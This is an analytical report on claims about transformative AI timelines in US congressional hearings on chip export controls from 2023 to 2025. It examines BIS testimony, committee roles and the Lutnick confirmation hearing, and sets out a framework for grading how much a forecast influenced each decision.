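# Claims about when transformative AI will arrive in US congressional hearings on chip export controls, 2023 to 2025

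## Chip controls, the committees that oversee them, and what counts as a timeline claim

US chip controls require companies to get a government licence before sending advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, or the machines that make such chips, to China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, introduced the main controls in October 2022 and has changed them many times since. From 2023 onwards, congressional committees questioned officials, company executives and outside experts about the controls. Some witnesses, though not all, expected AI to match or exceed human experts within a few years. They argued that this made the controls important because a lead in chips over those years would be unusually valuable.

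The case for chip controls depends partly on how soon one expects transformative AI. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman asked in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 whether AI progress would accelerate toward superintelligence or level off for a long time. If it accelerates, they argued, rivals will struggle to copy the technology quickly, and the United States should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* takes up the same question and, as its title suggests, considers the opposite answer. The usual objections to the controls concern harms that build up slowly: China works harder at making its own chips, and US firms lose the chance to keep Chinese customers dependent on them. These harms matter much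 less to someone who expects AGI in two years than to someone who expects it in thirty years or never.

### What the controls restrict

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, using thousands of chips working together. Running the finished model for users also takes chips. The supply of processing power, or compute, therefore limits how large a model a developer can train, how many experiments it can run and how many customers it can serve.

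Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, told a Senate subcommittee that leadership in AI depends on computing power, brain power and electrical power (Miller, 2025). He said the United States had a substantial lead in computing power and a shrinking one in talent, while China led in electricity. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) put more weight on chips, telling the House Foreign Affairs Committee that China's lack of them was the "central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States (FDD, 2026). In the same statement, FDD acknowledged that some influential people think Chinese chipmakers are catching up fast. If those people are right, the controls will delay China for less time.

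According to *Where the Chips Fall*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, the government first restricted chips, then the software and machinery for designing and making them, and then the components of that machinery.

The exact thresholds have mattered because Nvidia, the leading US designer of AI chips, has repeatedly redesigned its products to fit under them. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research staff, traces the sequence. The 2022 rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China that fell below the threshold because data moved between chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. BIS then decided that the 2022 rule still let China buy chips that could train models almost as well as the best ones, as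 CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* explains. In October 2023 it rewrote the rule to use a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which is roughly that performance divided by the chip's area. The new rule covered the A800 and H800. A month later Nvidia announced the H20, which has fewer processing cores than the H100 but fast memory, and suits running models better than training them.

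In 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. It also widened the foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to goods that foreign factories make with US technology. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme with three tiers. Eighteen partner countries were exempt, most others faced caps on the computing power they could import, and China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The Trump administration rescinded the rule within months. It blocked exports of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, reversed itself in July and cleared the more powerful H200 in December, according to *AI and the American Dream*, Feith's 2026 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee.

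### Who decides

BIS writes these rules under powers that Congress granted it, mainly in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and can tighten or loosen them without a new vote. Congress can override BIS by law, refuse to confirm its leaders, or demand information. Different committees hold these congressional powers.

In the House, bills on export controls go to the Foreign Affairs Committee. The *Rules of the House of Representatives* have listed export controls among that committee's subjects since January 1975, when the House moved them from its banking committee. The *Standing Rules of the Senate* assign export controls to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs. House Foreign Affairs also oversees BIS directly, and in June 2025 it called the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, as a witness (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2025).

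Nominations are handled differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Appointee Positions Requiring Senate Confirmation and Committees Handling Nominations* (2021) lists the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation for the Commerce Secretary, and Senate Banking for the BIS under secretary and its two assistant secretaries. The list dates from July 2021 and, according to the report, referrals can change, but Kessler's nomination followed the same pattern, and he was due before Senate Banking on 27 February 2025. Somewhat oddly, then, a future Commerce Secretary, who will oversee BIS, is questioned by a committee whose own list of subjects includes interstate commerce, fisheries and sports but not export controls.

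The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's list of subjects doesn't include export controls either. It does cover national security policy, foreign policy, and international economic policy related to foreign policy. That is enough to justify a hearing on chips and China, though any resulting bill would ordinarily go to the Banking Committee.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has the weakest formal powers of the five. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023), which created it, allowed it to investigate and make recommendations but not to act on bills, so it could not advance a chip bill. The House renewed it for 2025 and 2026, still without authority over bills, according to Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025). Its investigative brief changed from the state of the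 party's progress and its competition with the United States to policy recommendations for countering the threats the party poses. It can issue subpoenas, and its reports are due by 31 December 2026. Its members can still act on a witness's arguments when they vote on the House floor. They can also raise those arguments in other committees, since a seat on the Select Committee does not count against the usual limit on committee assignments.

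### What a hearing produces

Witnesses file a written statement before they appear. At the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the *Rules of the Select Committee* call for it two business days ahead and require its publication no later than a day after the witness appears. Although the statement doesn't show that any member read it, it is the best evidence of what a witness claims and how the witness defines the terms, because the witness, and often an employer, has had time to choose the words.

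The oral statement is shorter, limited to five minutes in the Select Committee unless the chair allows more. Senate witnesses also typically deliver a shortened version of their written text, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings*. Witnesses who keep a forecast in the oral statement wanted members to hear it. Staff may be the only people who saw a forecast left to a late page of an addendum.

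Each member then has five minutes for questions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015), House transcripts must be verbatim or nearly so, with only technical, grammatical and typographical corrections, although committees need not print them. An official transcript is therefore much better evidence than a newsletter's account of the same exchange. It can also help show who heard a claim. For example, the transcript of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) opens with the names of sixteen members present. But questions reveal less about members than they seem to. In the Senate, committee staff often draft them, and a question about AGI may show only that someone in the office thought the subject worth a brief question.

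After a hearing, members can send questions for the record, which the witness answers in writing. Select Committee members have a week to submit them. The answers tend to be careful and, from officials, guarded. An answer that arrives weeks after a hearing cannot explain what a member said there, but a nominee's answer may arrive while senators are still deciding how to vote. Senator Elizabeth Warren, for example, asked Kessler in a letter for written answers before any committee vote on his nomination (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

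The Select Committee puts every witness under oath, which most House committees rarely do. This does little to make forecasts reliable, since an honest forecast can still be wrong. The committee's disclosure rule is more useful. It requires private witnesses to say whether they have a fiduciary role, such as director or officer, in an organisation with an interest in the subject. Several forecasts came from people at companies that build AI. They know the technology firsthand, but their companies also gain when investors and governments expect rapid progress.

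### AGI, ASI and powerful AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds human experts at most intellectual work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes superintelligence as AI "far smarter and more capable than humans" and says that leading companies plan to pursue it once they reach AGI. On that account, ASI would come after AGI, so a claim about when AGI will arrive does not give a date for ASI.

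Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and then its head of policy, defined it for the Select Committee as systems that represent "a major advancement beyond today's capabilities", and also described it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" (Clark, 2025, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*). Almost any good year of progress might count as a major advance, whereas a country of geniuses would be something close to AGI working at enormous scale, so anyone checking the forecast later has to decide which standard to use.

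This report uses "transformative AI" to cover all three where their differences do not matter. Witnesses, however, use these terms loosely. Miller, for example, used "AGI threshold" to mean a discontinuous leap in technological progress. Someone could agree with him that no such leap is coming and still expect AI to reach expert level through steady improvement.

### Four kinds of statement about timing

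A timeline claim is a statement about when transformative AI will or will not arrive. Much of the talk about competition with China does not qualify. In November 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that China was "nanoseconds behind America", a remark that FDD quoted to House Foreign Affairs. He was comparing the two countries, not predicting when either would reach AGI. Clark's estimate that DeepSeek's R1 models were about six months behind the best US systems is not a timeline claim either, for the same reason.

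Timeline claims come in four kinds:

- A dated claim names a year, a number of years or a presidential term. Clark told the Select Committee in June 2025 that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027".
- A near-term claim without a date conveys that the technology is close and leaves the year open. At the same hearing Representative Jill Tokuda, summarising a witness's testimony, called ASI one of the largest existential threats "that we face right now", in a passage that Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reproduced.
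- Professed uncertainty leaves the timing open. CSET's testimony allowed that the companies' timelines might be "overly optimistic" and argued that AI of that level would transform the international order all the same.
- A denial rejects the idea that a threshold is coming. Miller wrote that he was "skeptical that we are headed toward an AGI threshold".

Tokuda's statement is a marginal case of a timeline claim because it is about danger, and a person can think a danger is urgent without thinking the technology is imminent. Dated claims also vary in strength. Clark's "could be buildable" is a weaker claim than "will exist", and it is harder to check whether some company could build a system by a certain month than whether one is already on sale.

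### Grading influence on a decision

A forecast made in a hearing may have no effect on what the government does, so this report uses four grades to describe how much a timeline claim figured in a particular decision, such as a rule, a licence, a bill or a confirmation vote.

| Grade | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Absent | The reasons that officials or members gave for the decision include no timeline claim. |
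| Mentioned | A member or official repeated the claim, or asked about it, in connection with the decision. |
| Relied on by a decision-maker | Someone with power over the decision gave the claim as a reason for it, in speech or in an official document. |
| Decisive | There is good reason to think the decision would have been different without the claim. |

The grade "absent" describes only the public record. Officials may have talked about AGI in private, and a later memoir or leaked memo could raise the grade. The standard for "mentioned" is easy to meet, and interest in AGI can easily be mistaken for evidence that a forecast influenced policy. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, said at the June 2025 hearing that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, according to Transformer. As he described it, the bill would require AGI to be aligned with human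 values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. That shows he took AGI seriously, but not that a forecast of its arrival changed his position on chip exports.

A claim counts as relied on only if the speaker had a say in the decision and tied the forecast to it. A general remark that AI is moving fast does not qualify, nor does a belief that chips are important. Brookings quotes Miller as writing that "the real cause" of the 2022 controls was a conclusion by the National Security Council about the progress that advanced chips would drive. An official could reach that conclusion without having any view on when AGI would arrive.

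Evidence that a timeline claim was "decisive" is the hardest to find, because chip decisions usually have several possible causes. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software in July 2025, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to US firms. Trade bargaining is enough to explain that reversal, whatever officials believed about AI. Calling a claim decisive would require evidence such as an official who changed position after hearing it and said so at the time, or internal papers showing that the recommendation depended on the forecast. It would also require some reason to think that trade, revenue and lobbying were not enough to explain the decision.

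## Hearings on chip controls in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024, the officials who ran the chip controls defended them in Congress mainly on military grounds. They said China would use advanced chips to design weapons, modernise its armed forces and monitor its own people. Three of their written statements and one full hearing transcript do not mention AGI or give a date for any future advance in AI. Members mostly wanted to know why BIS approved so many sales. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, combined a short forecast with advice on chips in July 2023, but he was speaking at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on regulating AI, and his forecast was not about AGI.

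Three people gave most of the testimony for BIS. Alan Estevez was the under secretary in charge of the bureau. Thea Kendler ran export administration, which writes rules and reviews licence applications, and Matthew Axelrod ran enforcement.

| Date | Committee | Hearing | BIS witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2023 | House Foreign Affairs | Combating the Generational Challenge of CCP Aggression | Estevez |
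| 31 May 2023 | Senate Banking | Countering China: Advancing U.S. National Security, Economic Security, and Foreign Policy | Kendler, Axelrod |
| 20 July 2023 | House Select Committee | The Biden Administration's PRC Strategy | Kendler |
| 12 December 2023 | House Foreign Affairs, oversight subcommittee | Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part II | Kendler, Axelrod |
| 17 January 2024 | House Foreign Affairs, Indo-Pacific subcommittee | Protecting Emerging Technologies for Peace and Stability in the Indo-Pacific | Kendler |
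| 21 March 2024 | House Foreign Affairs | Countering China on the World Stage | Estevez |

### Why officials wanted to keep the chips from China

Estevez gave the House Foreign Affairs Committee a short version of the case in February 2023. He warned that many of the powerful chips in consumer goods can also run mass surveillance in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghur minority, or help model and develop nuclear missiles (*Combating the Generational Challenge of CCP Aggression*, 2023). He also called China's stated aim of global dominance in AI a real threat. He did not say in his oral statement what dominance would consist of or when China might achieve it.

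In *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2023) explained to the Senate Banking Committee that May why BIS had restricted advanced chips. She wrote that China's leaders want a "world class military" and hope to overtake the United States by leading in AI and several other technologies. Their strategy of military-civil fusion deliberately blurs the line between commercial and military work, and they can demand information and help from companies that have little choice but to agree. A chip sold to an ordinary Chinese business may therefore end up being used by the military. AI can make military planning, logistics and decisions faster and more accurate, and can help with radar, jamming and signals intelligence. It can also power facial recognition systems that police use against minorities. All of these uses depend on supercomputing, which requires advanced chips.

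Every use on Kendler's list was either already possible in 2023 or a modest extension of what was possible. This made the argument easy to defend, because people could accept it whether they expected AGI in two years or never. The list is less clear about why the controls had to cover the most powerful chips, since facial recognition, for example, runs well on much weaker hardware.

Kendler reused much of this text for the House oversight subcommittee in December, again as a *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2023). She added the October 2023 rules and sections on Russia, Chinese retaliation and emerging technology. In May she had said that BIS made the October 2022 measures to address "our AI concerns", but in December she changed this phrase to "our national security concerns". This may just be editing, and the AI concerns in the May version were the military and surveillance ones described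 above. Even in that version, she did not mention systems that match human experts.

She made the same argument in her spoken testimony. According to SIFMA's *House Select Committee on the CCP* (2023), a summary by the trade association for US securities firms, she told the Select Committee in July that the October 2022 rule had been extremely effective against China's use of AI and supercomputing to develop its military. The Washington Times (2023) led its account of that hearing with brain warfare and toxin weapons, which belonged to a different part of her work. In her May statement, she cited brain-control research as a reason for restricting a Chinese military medical academy, and toxins as a reason to consider controls on machines that make peptides.

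The following January, Kendler told the Indo-Pacific subcommittee that BIS had updated the chip rule so that the most advanced chips would not support the Chinese military or "AI modeling of hypersonic missiles" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Protecting Emerging Technologies for Peace and Stability in the Indo-Pacific*, 2024). At the same hearing, C.S. Eliot Kang, an assistant secretary of state, said the government protects AI because it can help develop or improve weapons of mass destruction. Kang added that the reason was national security, not economic competitiveness.

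Officials had good reasons to keep their arguments to national security and foreign policy. The Export Control Reform Act directs BIS towards those concerns, and the Chinese government was accusing the United States of using the controls to hold back its economy. Estevez denied that the controls were economic warfare, and Kendler wrote that BIS had "focused solely" on security and foreign policy when it issued the rules. An argument that the United States must reach a transformative technology first would have been harder to separate from the aim China alleged. That would have been a sensible reason to leave the argument out of the testimony, but whether it was the actual reason is a guess.

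### What members pressed on

At the February 2023 hearing, the committee's chairman, Michael McCaul, said that in one six-month period BIS had approved licences worth $60 billion for sales to Huawei, the telecoms company, and $40 billion for sales to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. Both were on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods. He also said that from January to March 2022 BIS denied 8 per cent of applications and approved more than $23 billion worth for Chinese companies on the list. The Washington Times (2023) reported the $23 billion as a six-month total, so the period is uncertain.

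Estevez replied that the Entity List was not a blanket embargo. Under a policy inherited from the first Trump administration, companies could still get licences to sell items below the level of 5G and cloud computing to Huawei. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat, objected to the statistics, saying that companies rarely apply for a licence they expect BIS to refuse, so approvals will always far outnumber denials.

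Kendler made the same point with different numbers. In 2022 BIS and its partner agencies reviewed 5,064 applications for exports and re-exports to China, and denied or returned without action about 26 per cent of them. Applications for China took about 90 days on average, against 43 for other countries, and their number had fallen by 26.2 per cent in a year. Her 26 per cent is not directly comparable with McCaul's 8 per cent, because it covers all of China and counts returned applications as well as denials. Neither figure measures how many advanced AI chips went to China, which would matter most to a member worried about AGI.

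Members of both parties also worried that BIS was too small for the job. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears* (2023) covers the first part of the oversight subcommittee's review, on 11 May 2023. Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, told the subcommittee to consider doubling or even quadrupling the bureau's resources.

The Select Committee's chairman, Mike Gallagher, wanted the rules to go further. In *Chairman Gallagher's Opening Remarks at the Biden Administration's PRC Strategy Hearing*, Gallagher (2023) called the October 2022 controls historic. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that at the same hearing he complained that newer measures were stuck in "interagency purgatory" and asked the witnesses to ban technology exports to Huawei. He suspected that the administration had given up new Huawei controls to calm relations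 with Beijing. Other members asked about the trade deficit, critical minerals and electric vehicles.

Later that month the Select Committee held another hearing, on technological competition. The American Institute of Physics reported that Gallagher compared US research spending to pouring money into a bucket with holes, and named enforcement of export controls as one way to plug them. He and Raja Krishnamoorthi then wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to tighten the chip rules.

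BIS tightened the chip controls in October 2023. Besides setting new performance thresholds, the update stopped companies headquartered in China from obtaining controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and required exporters to notify the government before selling certain chips at or just below the limits. Kendler told the House that the changes were meant to make the original policy work, not to pursue a new objective. The letter may have added some pressure, but Nvidia's redesigned chips had already given BIS a reason to act.

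The enforcement cases Axelrod described were concrete and mostly had nothing to do with AI chips. His May statement is in the same file as that of a Treasury official, Rosenberg (2023), in *Countering China*. The largest case in his statement was a $300 million penalty against Seagate, which had kept selling hard disk drives to Huawei for a year after its two competitors stopped. Axelrod also wrote that inspectors had completed more than 90 checks on buyers in China in seven months, after more than two years in which Beijing had allowed none. He mentioned the "increasingly rapid development of technology" that might give a country a military advantage, but this remark about pace is too general to count as a timeline claim.

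The controls' effectiveness became harder to defend. In both May and December 2023, Kendler cited SMIC's removal of its 14-nanometre process from the list of services on its website as evidence that the controls were working. By December this was weak evidence, because Huawei had released a phone with a more advanced chip made by SMIC. In October, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had told the Senate Commerce Committee that the reports about that chip were disturbing and that her department needed stronger enforcement tools. Her remarks were about Chinese manufacturing and don't establish whether anyone at the hearing raised AGI.

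Estevez faced the same problem on 21 March 2024, when he returned to the House Foreign Affairs Committee for its hearing *Countering China on the World Stage* (2024). According to Export Compliance Daily's *China's SMIC 'Potentially' Violated US Export Controls, BIS Leader Says* (2024), he told members that SMIC had "potentially" broken US law by making 7-nanometre chips with American equipment bought before BIS updated its rules on chipmaking tools. He would not say whether BIS was investigating. McCaul's complaints were still about the Chinese military. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul Delivers Remarks at Hearing on Countering China* (2024) gives the spy balloon and the hypersonic missile programme as his examples of what American technology was fuelling.

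At the December 2023 hearing, the oversight subcommittee's questions centred on the administration's decision a month earlier to take the Chinese Ministry of Public Security's Institute of Forensic Science off the Entity List, according to *House Panel Grills BIS Leaders* in the trade newsletter WTTL. The institute, a police laboratory, had been listed because of abuses against Uyghurs. The subcommittee's chairman, Brian Mast, doubted that BIS was blocking much, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *China's Offer To Fight Fentanyl Market Dubious, House Foreign Affairs Chair Says*. In January, two members of the Indo-Pacific subcommittee, Young Kim and Andy Barr, asked about the removal again. Kendler and Kang answered that it had secured Chinese help against fentanyl. Kendler said that the government sometimes makes "tradeoffs to protect our national security", but Barr did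 not think such tradeoffs were necessary.

The laboratory had nothing to do with chips, but the exchange is relevant because officials said under questioning that they had loosened an export restriction to get something else from China. They would have had to weigh a forecast about AI against bargains of that kind.

A smaller group of members worried that the controls harmed American companies and workers. Brad Sherman told Kendler in January 2024 that when the United States refuses a sale, a foreign company may make it and grow stronger, and that a slow approval can lose the business too. Warren Davidson said that Silfex, a silicon wafer maker in his Ohio district, might have to cut many jobs because it could not export. Kendler declined to discuss a particular company and offered to follow up.

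Gerald Connolly asked what would happen to the world's chip supply if China took Taiwan, which he said made about 90 per cent of memory chips. That figure usually refers to the most advanced logic chips, not memory. Kendler repeatedly answered by talking about export controls, then conceded that they did not fit the question.

### What officials said about future AI

In both of her 2023 statements, Kendler came closest to the idea of AGI when she quoted the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that had reported in 2021. The commission thought that a machine able to perceive, evaluate and act "more quickly and accurately than a human" would bring an advantage in any field, civilian or military. That breadth resembles AGI, but the commission was explaining why AI has both civilian and military uses, and Kendler quoted it for the same purpose. She did not forecast in either statement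 when machines will outperform people in every field.

She also told the Indo-Pacific subcommittee that BIS controls generally set a technical floor, so they already cover improved products that do not exist yet. This lets BIS restrict the chips used for future AI without predicting what that AI will do. However, companies can still design chips that fall just under the floor, as Nvidia had already done.

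At the same hearing, Nathan Fick, the State Department's ambassador for digital policy, said the United States was trying to "buy as much time as we can". He was talking about deterring an attack on Taiwan for long enough to build chip factories elsewhere, though the phrase could be mistaken for an argument about a race to AGI if quoted alone.

None of the complete texts contains a timeline claim. These texts are Kendler's statements of 31 May and 12 December 2023, the May statements of Axelrod and two Treasury officials, and the transcript of 17 January 2024. The opening statements of February 2023 and the first five members' questions contain no timeline claims either. The accounts of the July 2023 and March 2024 hearings also mention no forecast, but they are much weaker evidence. SIFMA, for example, summarized a whole hearing in a few short paragraphs for financial firms and would have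 had little reason to include a passing remark about AGI.

In her written testimony, Kendler justified the controls by citing military modernisation, weapons and surveillance, not the approach of AGI. The written statements were the natural place for BIS to make the timeline argument publicly, so on the scale of influence set out earlier, the argument is absent from these defences of the controls. Members may still have raised AGI in the spoken exchanges of May and December 2023 or in written questions afterwards.

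The lack of claims about AGI timing is even weaker evidence of what officials believed, because they testified for a department, in prepared language, and much of what they knew was classified. No one in the complete texts says that AGI is far off, either. An official who privately expected it by 2027 could have given all of Kendler's testimony without contradicting that view.

### Amodei's forecast and his advice on chips

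Speakers discussed the future more at hearings about AI itself. At the House Science Committee on 22 June 2023, the chairman, Frank Lucas, said many experts thought AI was as transformative as electricity and the internet. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said some people saw a risk to the existence of society. Neither gave a date for these possibilities in their opening statements, according to the transcript, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

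The following month, Amodei told the Judiciary subcommittee that some steps in making a biological weapon required hard-to-find knowledge, and that AI systems of the time could supply only part of it. Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, he saw a substantial risk that AI would supply the rest and allow many more people to attempt a large-scale attack. His first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines and chips to the trained models on the servers of companies such as his own, so that the United States could keep its lead and keep the technology away from people who would misuse it.

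He made this forecast, which ran to about the middle of 2026, in the same testimony as his advice on chips. It was not a claim about when AGI would arrive. An AI system could give dangerous help with biology while remaining worse than human experts at most other intellectual work, so the forecast could come true even if AGI had not arrived by then.

Amodei also described a different danger. Kendler and Estevez of BIS feared what the Chinese state would do with chips, whereas his biological scenario involved anyone with access to a capable model, including an American one. Limiting China's chip supply would do little to stop such a person, which helps explain why his recommendation also covered the security of the models themselves. The part about chips fits better with his other aim, preserving the American lead.

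There is no evidence that the forecast reached the officials in charge of export controls, or that they found it useful. The Judiciary Committee does not handle export control bills. When Kendler testified to the House that December, she gave the same military reasons as in May, mostly in the same words.

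## Commerce nominees and officials before Congress in 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model, R1, that seemed to rival the best American ones. Senators questioning the new administration's Commerce nominees repeatedly raised it but showed much less interest in AGI. Howard Lutnick, the nominee for Commerce Secretary, appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 January, and only one question in more than three hours mentioned AGI. He said he was concerned that China might reach AGI first, but he gave no date and nobody asked him for one. A month later Jeffrey Kessler, the nominee to run BIS, told the Senate Banking Committee that China was catching up in AI. His prepared statement contains no forecast of where the technology was heading.

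### Why DeepSeek worried the senators

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, the day President Trump took office. A week later, Nvidia's market value fell by about $600 billion as investors worried that AI companies might need fewer expensive chips than they had assumed. Lutnick appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee soon afterwards (*Nomination of Howard Lutnick, Nominee to Be Secretary, U.S. Department of Commerce*, 2025). Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, listed BIS first among his responsibilities and said the job "just got a lot bigger" because of the news from China.

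In a written question, Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, raised DeepSeek's claim that it had trained its R1 model on less advanced chips. Moran thought this challenged the usual belief that restricting advanced chips would slow China's progress in AI. One could conclude that the controls were not worth their cost, or that they had been too loose and too late. R1 could not show which conclusion was right, because nobody knew what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited access to the best chips, or with no American chips at all.

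DeepSeek had used Nvidia's H800, which was legal to sell to China until October 2023. This fits the view that the first version of the controls was too loose. It is also a reason to be cautious about Lutnick's repeated claim that DeepSeek must have cheated.

Senator Deb Fischer said the United States and China were in a "dead heat", and Senator Ted Budd thought China "might not be as far behind as we assumed". Neither remark is a claim about when transformative AI will arrive. How much a lead matters depends on how near AGI is, but no one at the hearing said how long a lead the United States needed or why it needed one.

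Senators also used DeepSeek to support policies they already favoured:

- Budd asked how the United States could turn the disruption into an opportunity. He quoted the investor Garry Tan, who had predicted that "a thousand flowers will bloom" because of it.
- Eric Schmitt hoped for a "Sputnik moment" that would turn attention away from controlling AI and protecting established companies.
- Andy Kim mentioned DeepSeek before asking about a successor to the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories.
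- John Curtis doubted that the model was as cheap as reported, and called it "TikTok on steroids" because of the influence it might give the Chinese Communist Party.

Senators spent more of the hearing on rural broadband, tariffs and federal spending than on these subjects. Many also asked about the country's fisheries, which the Commerce Department manages.

### Lutnick on chips, theft and tariffs

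Lutnick had run the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald for more than thirty years. He told Fischer that DeepSeek had relied on Meta's "open platform" and on large numbers of Nvidia chips, which it had bought by finding ways around the rules. He said China was free to compete but should "stop using our tools to compete with us". He promised to be very strong on this and said he was thrilled to oversee BIS.

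His other answers were harsher. He told Todd Young that DeepSeek had kept its costs down by using what it had "taken from us, stolen from us, or leveraged from us". He told Budd that "they stole things, they broke in". At the hearing, he offered no evidence of a break-in.

These accusations call for different remedies. Meta publishes models that anyone can download, so a Chinese developer can build on them without importing chips. BIS can address smuggling through enforcement, but chips bought legally before a rule changed call for better rules. Schmitt also raised distillation, in which a developer sends a huge number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Chip controls do little to prevent that, because the stronger model can run on chips in the United States. Lutnick's promise to stop China from using American tools could cover any of these, and he did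 not say which chips he would stop companies from selling.

He was more specific about tariffs, telling Budd that export controls without tariffs to back them were like a game of "whack-a-mole", in which BIS blocks one route and China finds another. He wanted to remind China how much it depends on trade with the United States, so that "when we say no, the answer is no."

This might work if the Chinese government could stop the evasion and cared enough about its exports to do so. But a tariff falls on Chinese goods in general, and the middleman who smuggles chips may not export anything to the United States. Lutnick did not say what China would have to do to avoid the tariffs. Earlier in the hearing he had described a similar plan for Canada and Mexico, which could avoid tariffs if they both closed their borders to migrants and fentanyl. Doing the same with chips would bring export controls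 into trade negotiations, where China might ask the United States to loosen them in exchange for other concessions.

Several senators also asked about the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that worked on testing AI models. Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said it was unclear what would replace it after Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. The Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, thought it had politicised technical standards. Lutnick wanted the department to write AI standards the way it already wrote cybersecurity standards. When Cantwell pressed him, he said he favoured "standards, not safety", though he allowed that the two might turn out to be the same. None of the senators used the exchange to ask what AI models might be able to do by the end of the president's term.

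### The one question about AGI

Near the end of his five minutes, Budd asked whether Lutnick was concerned that the United States was so focused on regulating its own AI that China might take the lead, "unlocking AGI or artificial general intelligence before we do". Lutnick answered "Yes." When Budd asked how to avoid this, Lutnick said that America had succeeded with the internet by doing things "the American way", and that it should now set AI standards for the world to follow.

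The question assumes that AGI is possible and that it matters who builds it first. Neither the question nor Lutnick's answer defines AGI or suggests when it might arrive, and it is unclear which part of the question he was agreeing with. He had spent most of the hearing criticising China and excessive regulation, so he could have said yes without having thought much about AGI.

The exchange therefore contains none of the four kinds of timeline claim. Someone who expects AGI in thirty years could also worry about China getting there first, though less urgently.

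Budd also connected AGI to domestic regulation, not to chips. He had asked about DeepSeek's chips a few minutes earlier, and Lutnick had answered by discussing tariffs and enforcement. Neither argued that export controls mattered more because AGI was near. Soon afterwards, Schmitt called AI "the real race" and warned that civilisations had fallen after losing a race for technology with military uses, but he did not mention AGI or give a date.

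The printed record also includes a statement from Alliance for the Future, a group that supported Lutnick's nomination. In it, the group complained that the Commerce Department had been used to "amplify AI fears with no basis in fact". This complaint was about warnings of AI's dangers, not about whether AGI is coming.

### What Lutnick committed to in writing

Senators had until the end of the next day, Thursday, to send written questions, and Lutnick had until the end of Saturday to answer them. Cantwell alone sent 109. The first four were about AI exports and BIS (Senate Commerce Committee, *Democratic Questions for the Record*, 2025).

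| Cantwell's question | Lutnick's answer |
|---|---|
| How would he get AI export controls right and focus them on the most current threats? | The president had ordered a review. He could not speak to it before he was confirmed, but the issue was a top priority. |
| Was he reviewing the Biden administration's AI export rule, and how would he use the public comments on it? | The review would cover it, and he would take "appropriate action in due course". |
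| What did he expect to happen to the rule? | He was "not in a position to predict the outcome". |
| Did BIS need more resources? | Trump had consistently asked for more money for BIS in his first term. Lutnick would work with Congress on the right amount. |

The rule was the AI Diffusion Rule. Lutnick's answers left him free to keep, rewrite or scrap it, and the administration soon scrapped it. Cantwell's fourth question was more pointed than the answer suggests. She cited the previous secretary, Gina Raimondo, who had said that BIS had the same budget as a decade earlier but twice as many licence requests.

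Lutnick told Republicans little more. Budd asked whether the same rule, which he said put quotas on computing power for 150 countries, might make American companies lose their lead. Lutnick replied that he should not get ahead of the review. When Moran asked him to work on controls that would deal with China's military modernisation, Lutnick wrote "Absolutely." Tim Sheehy complained that chip controls had sometimes harmed American companies, including some in Montana, and asked for a review to make sure American companies benefited. Lutnick agreed to that as well. To keep both promises, he would have to decide case by case whose interests came first, and he did not say how. When John Hickenlooper asked about balancing the protection of technology against American competitiveness, Lutnick called it "a central question moving forward" and promised to collect views.

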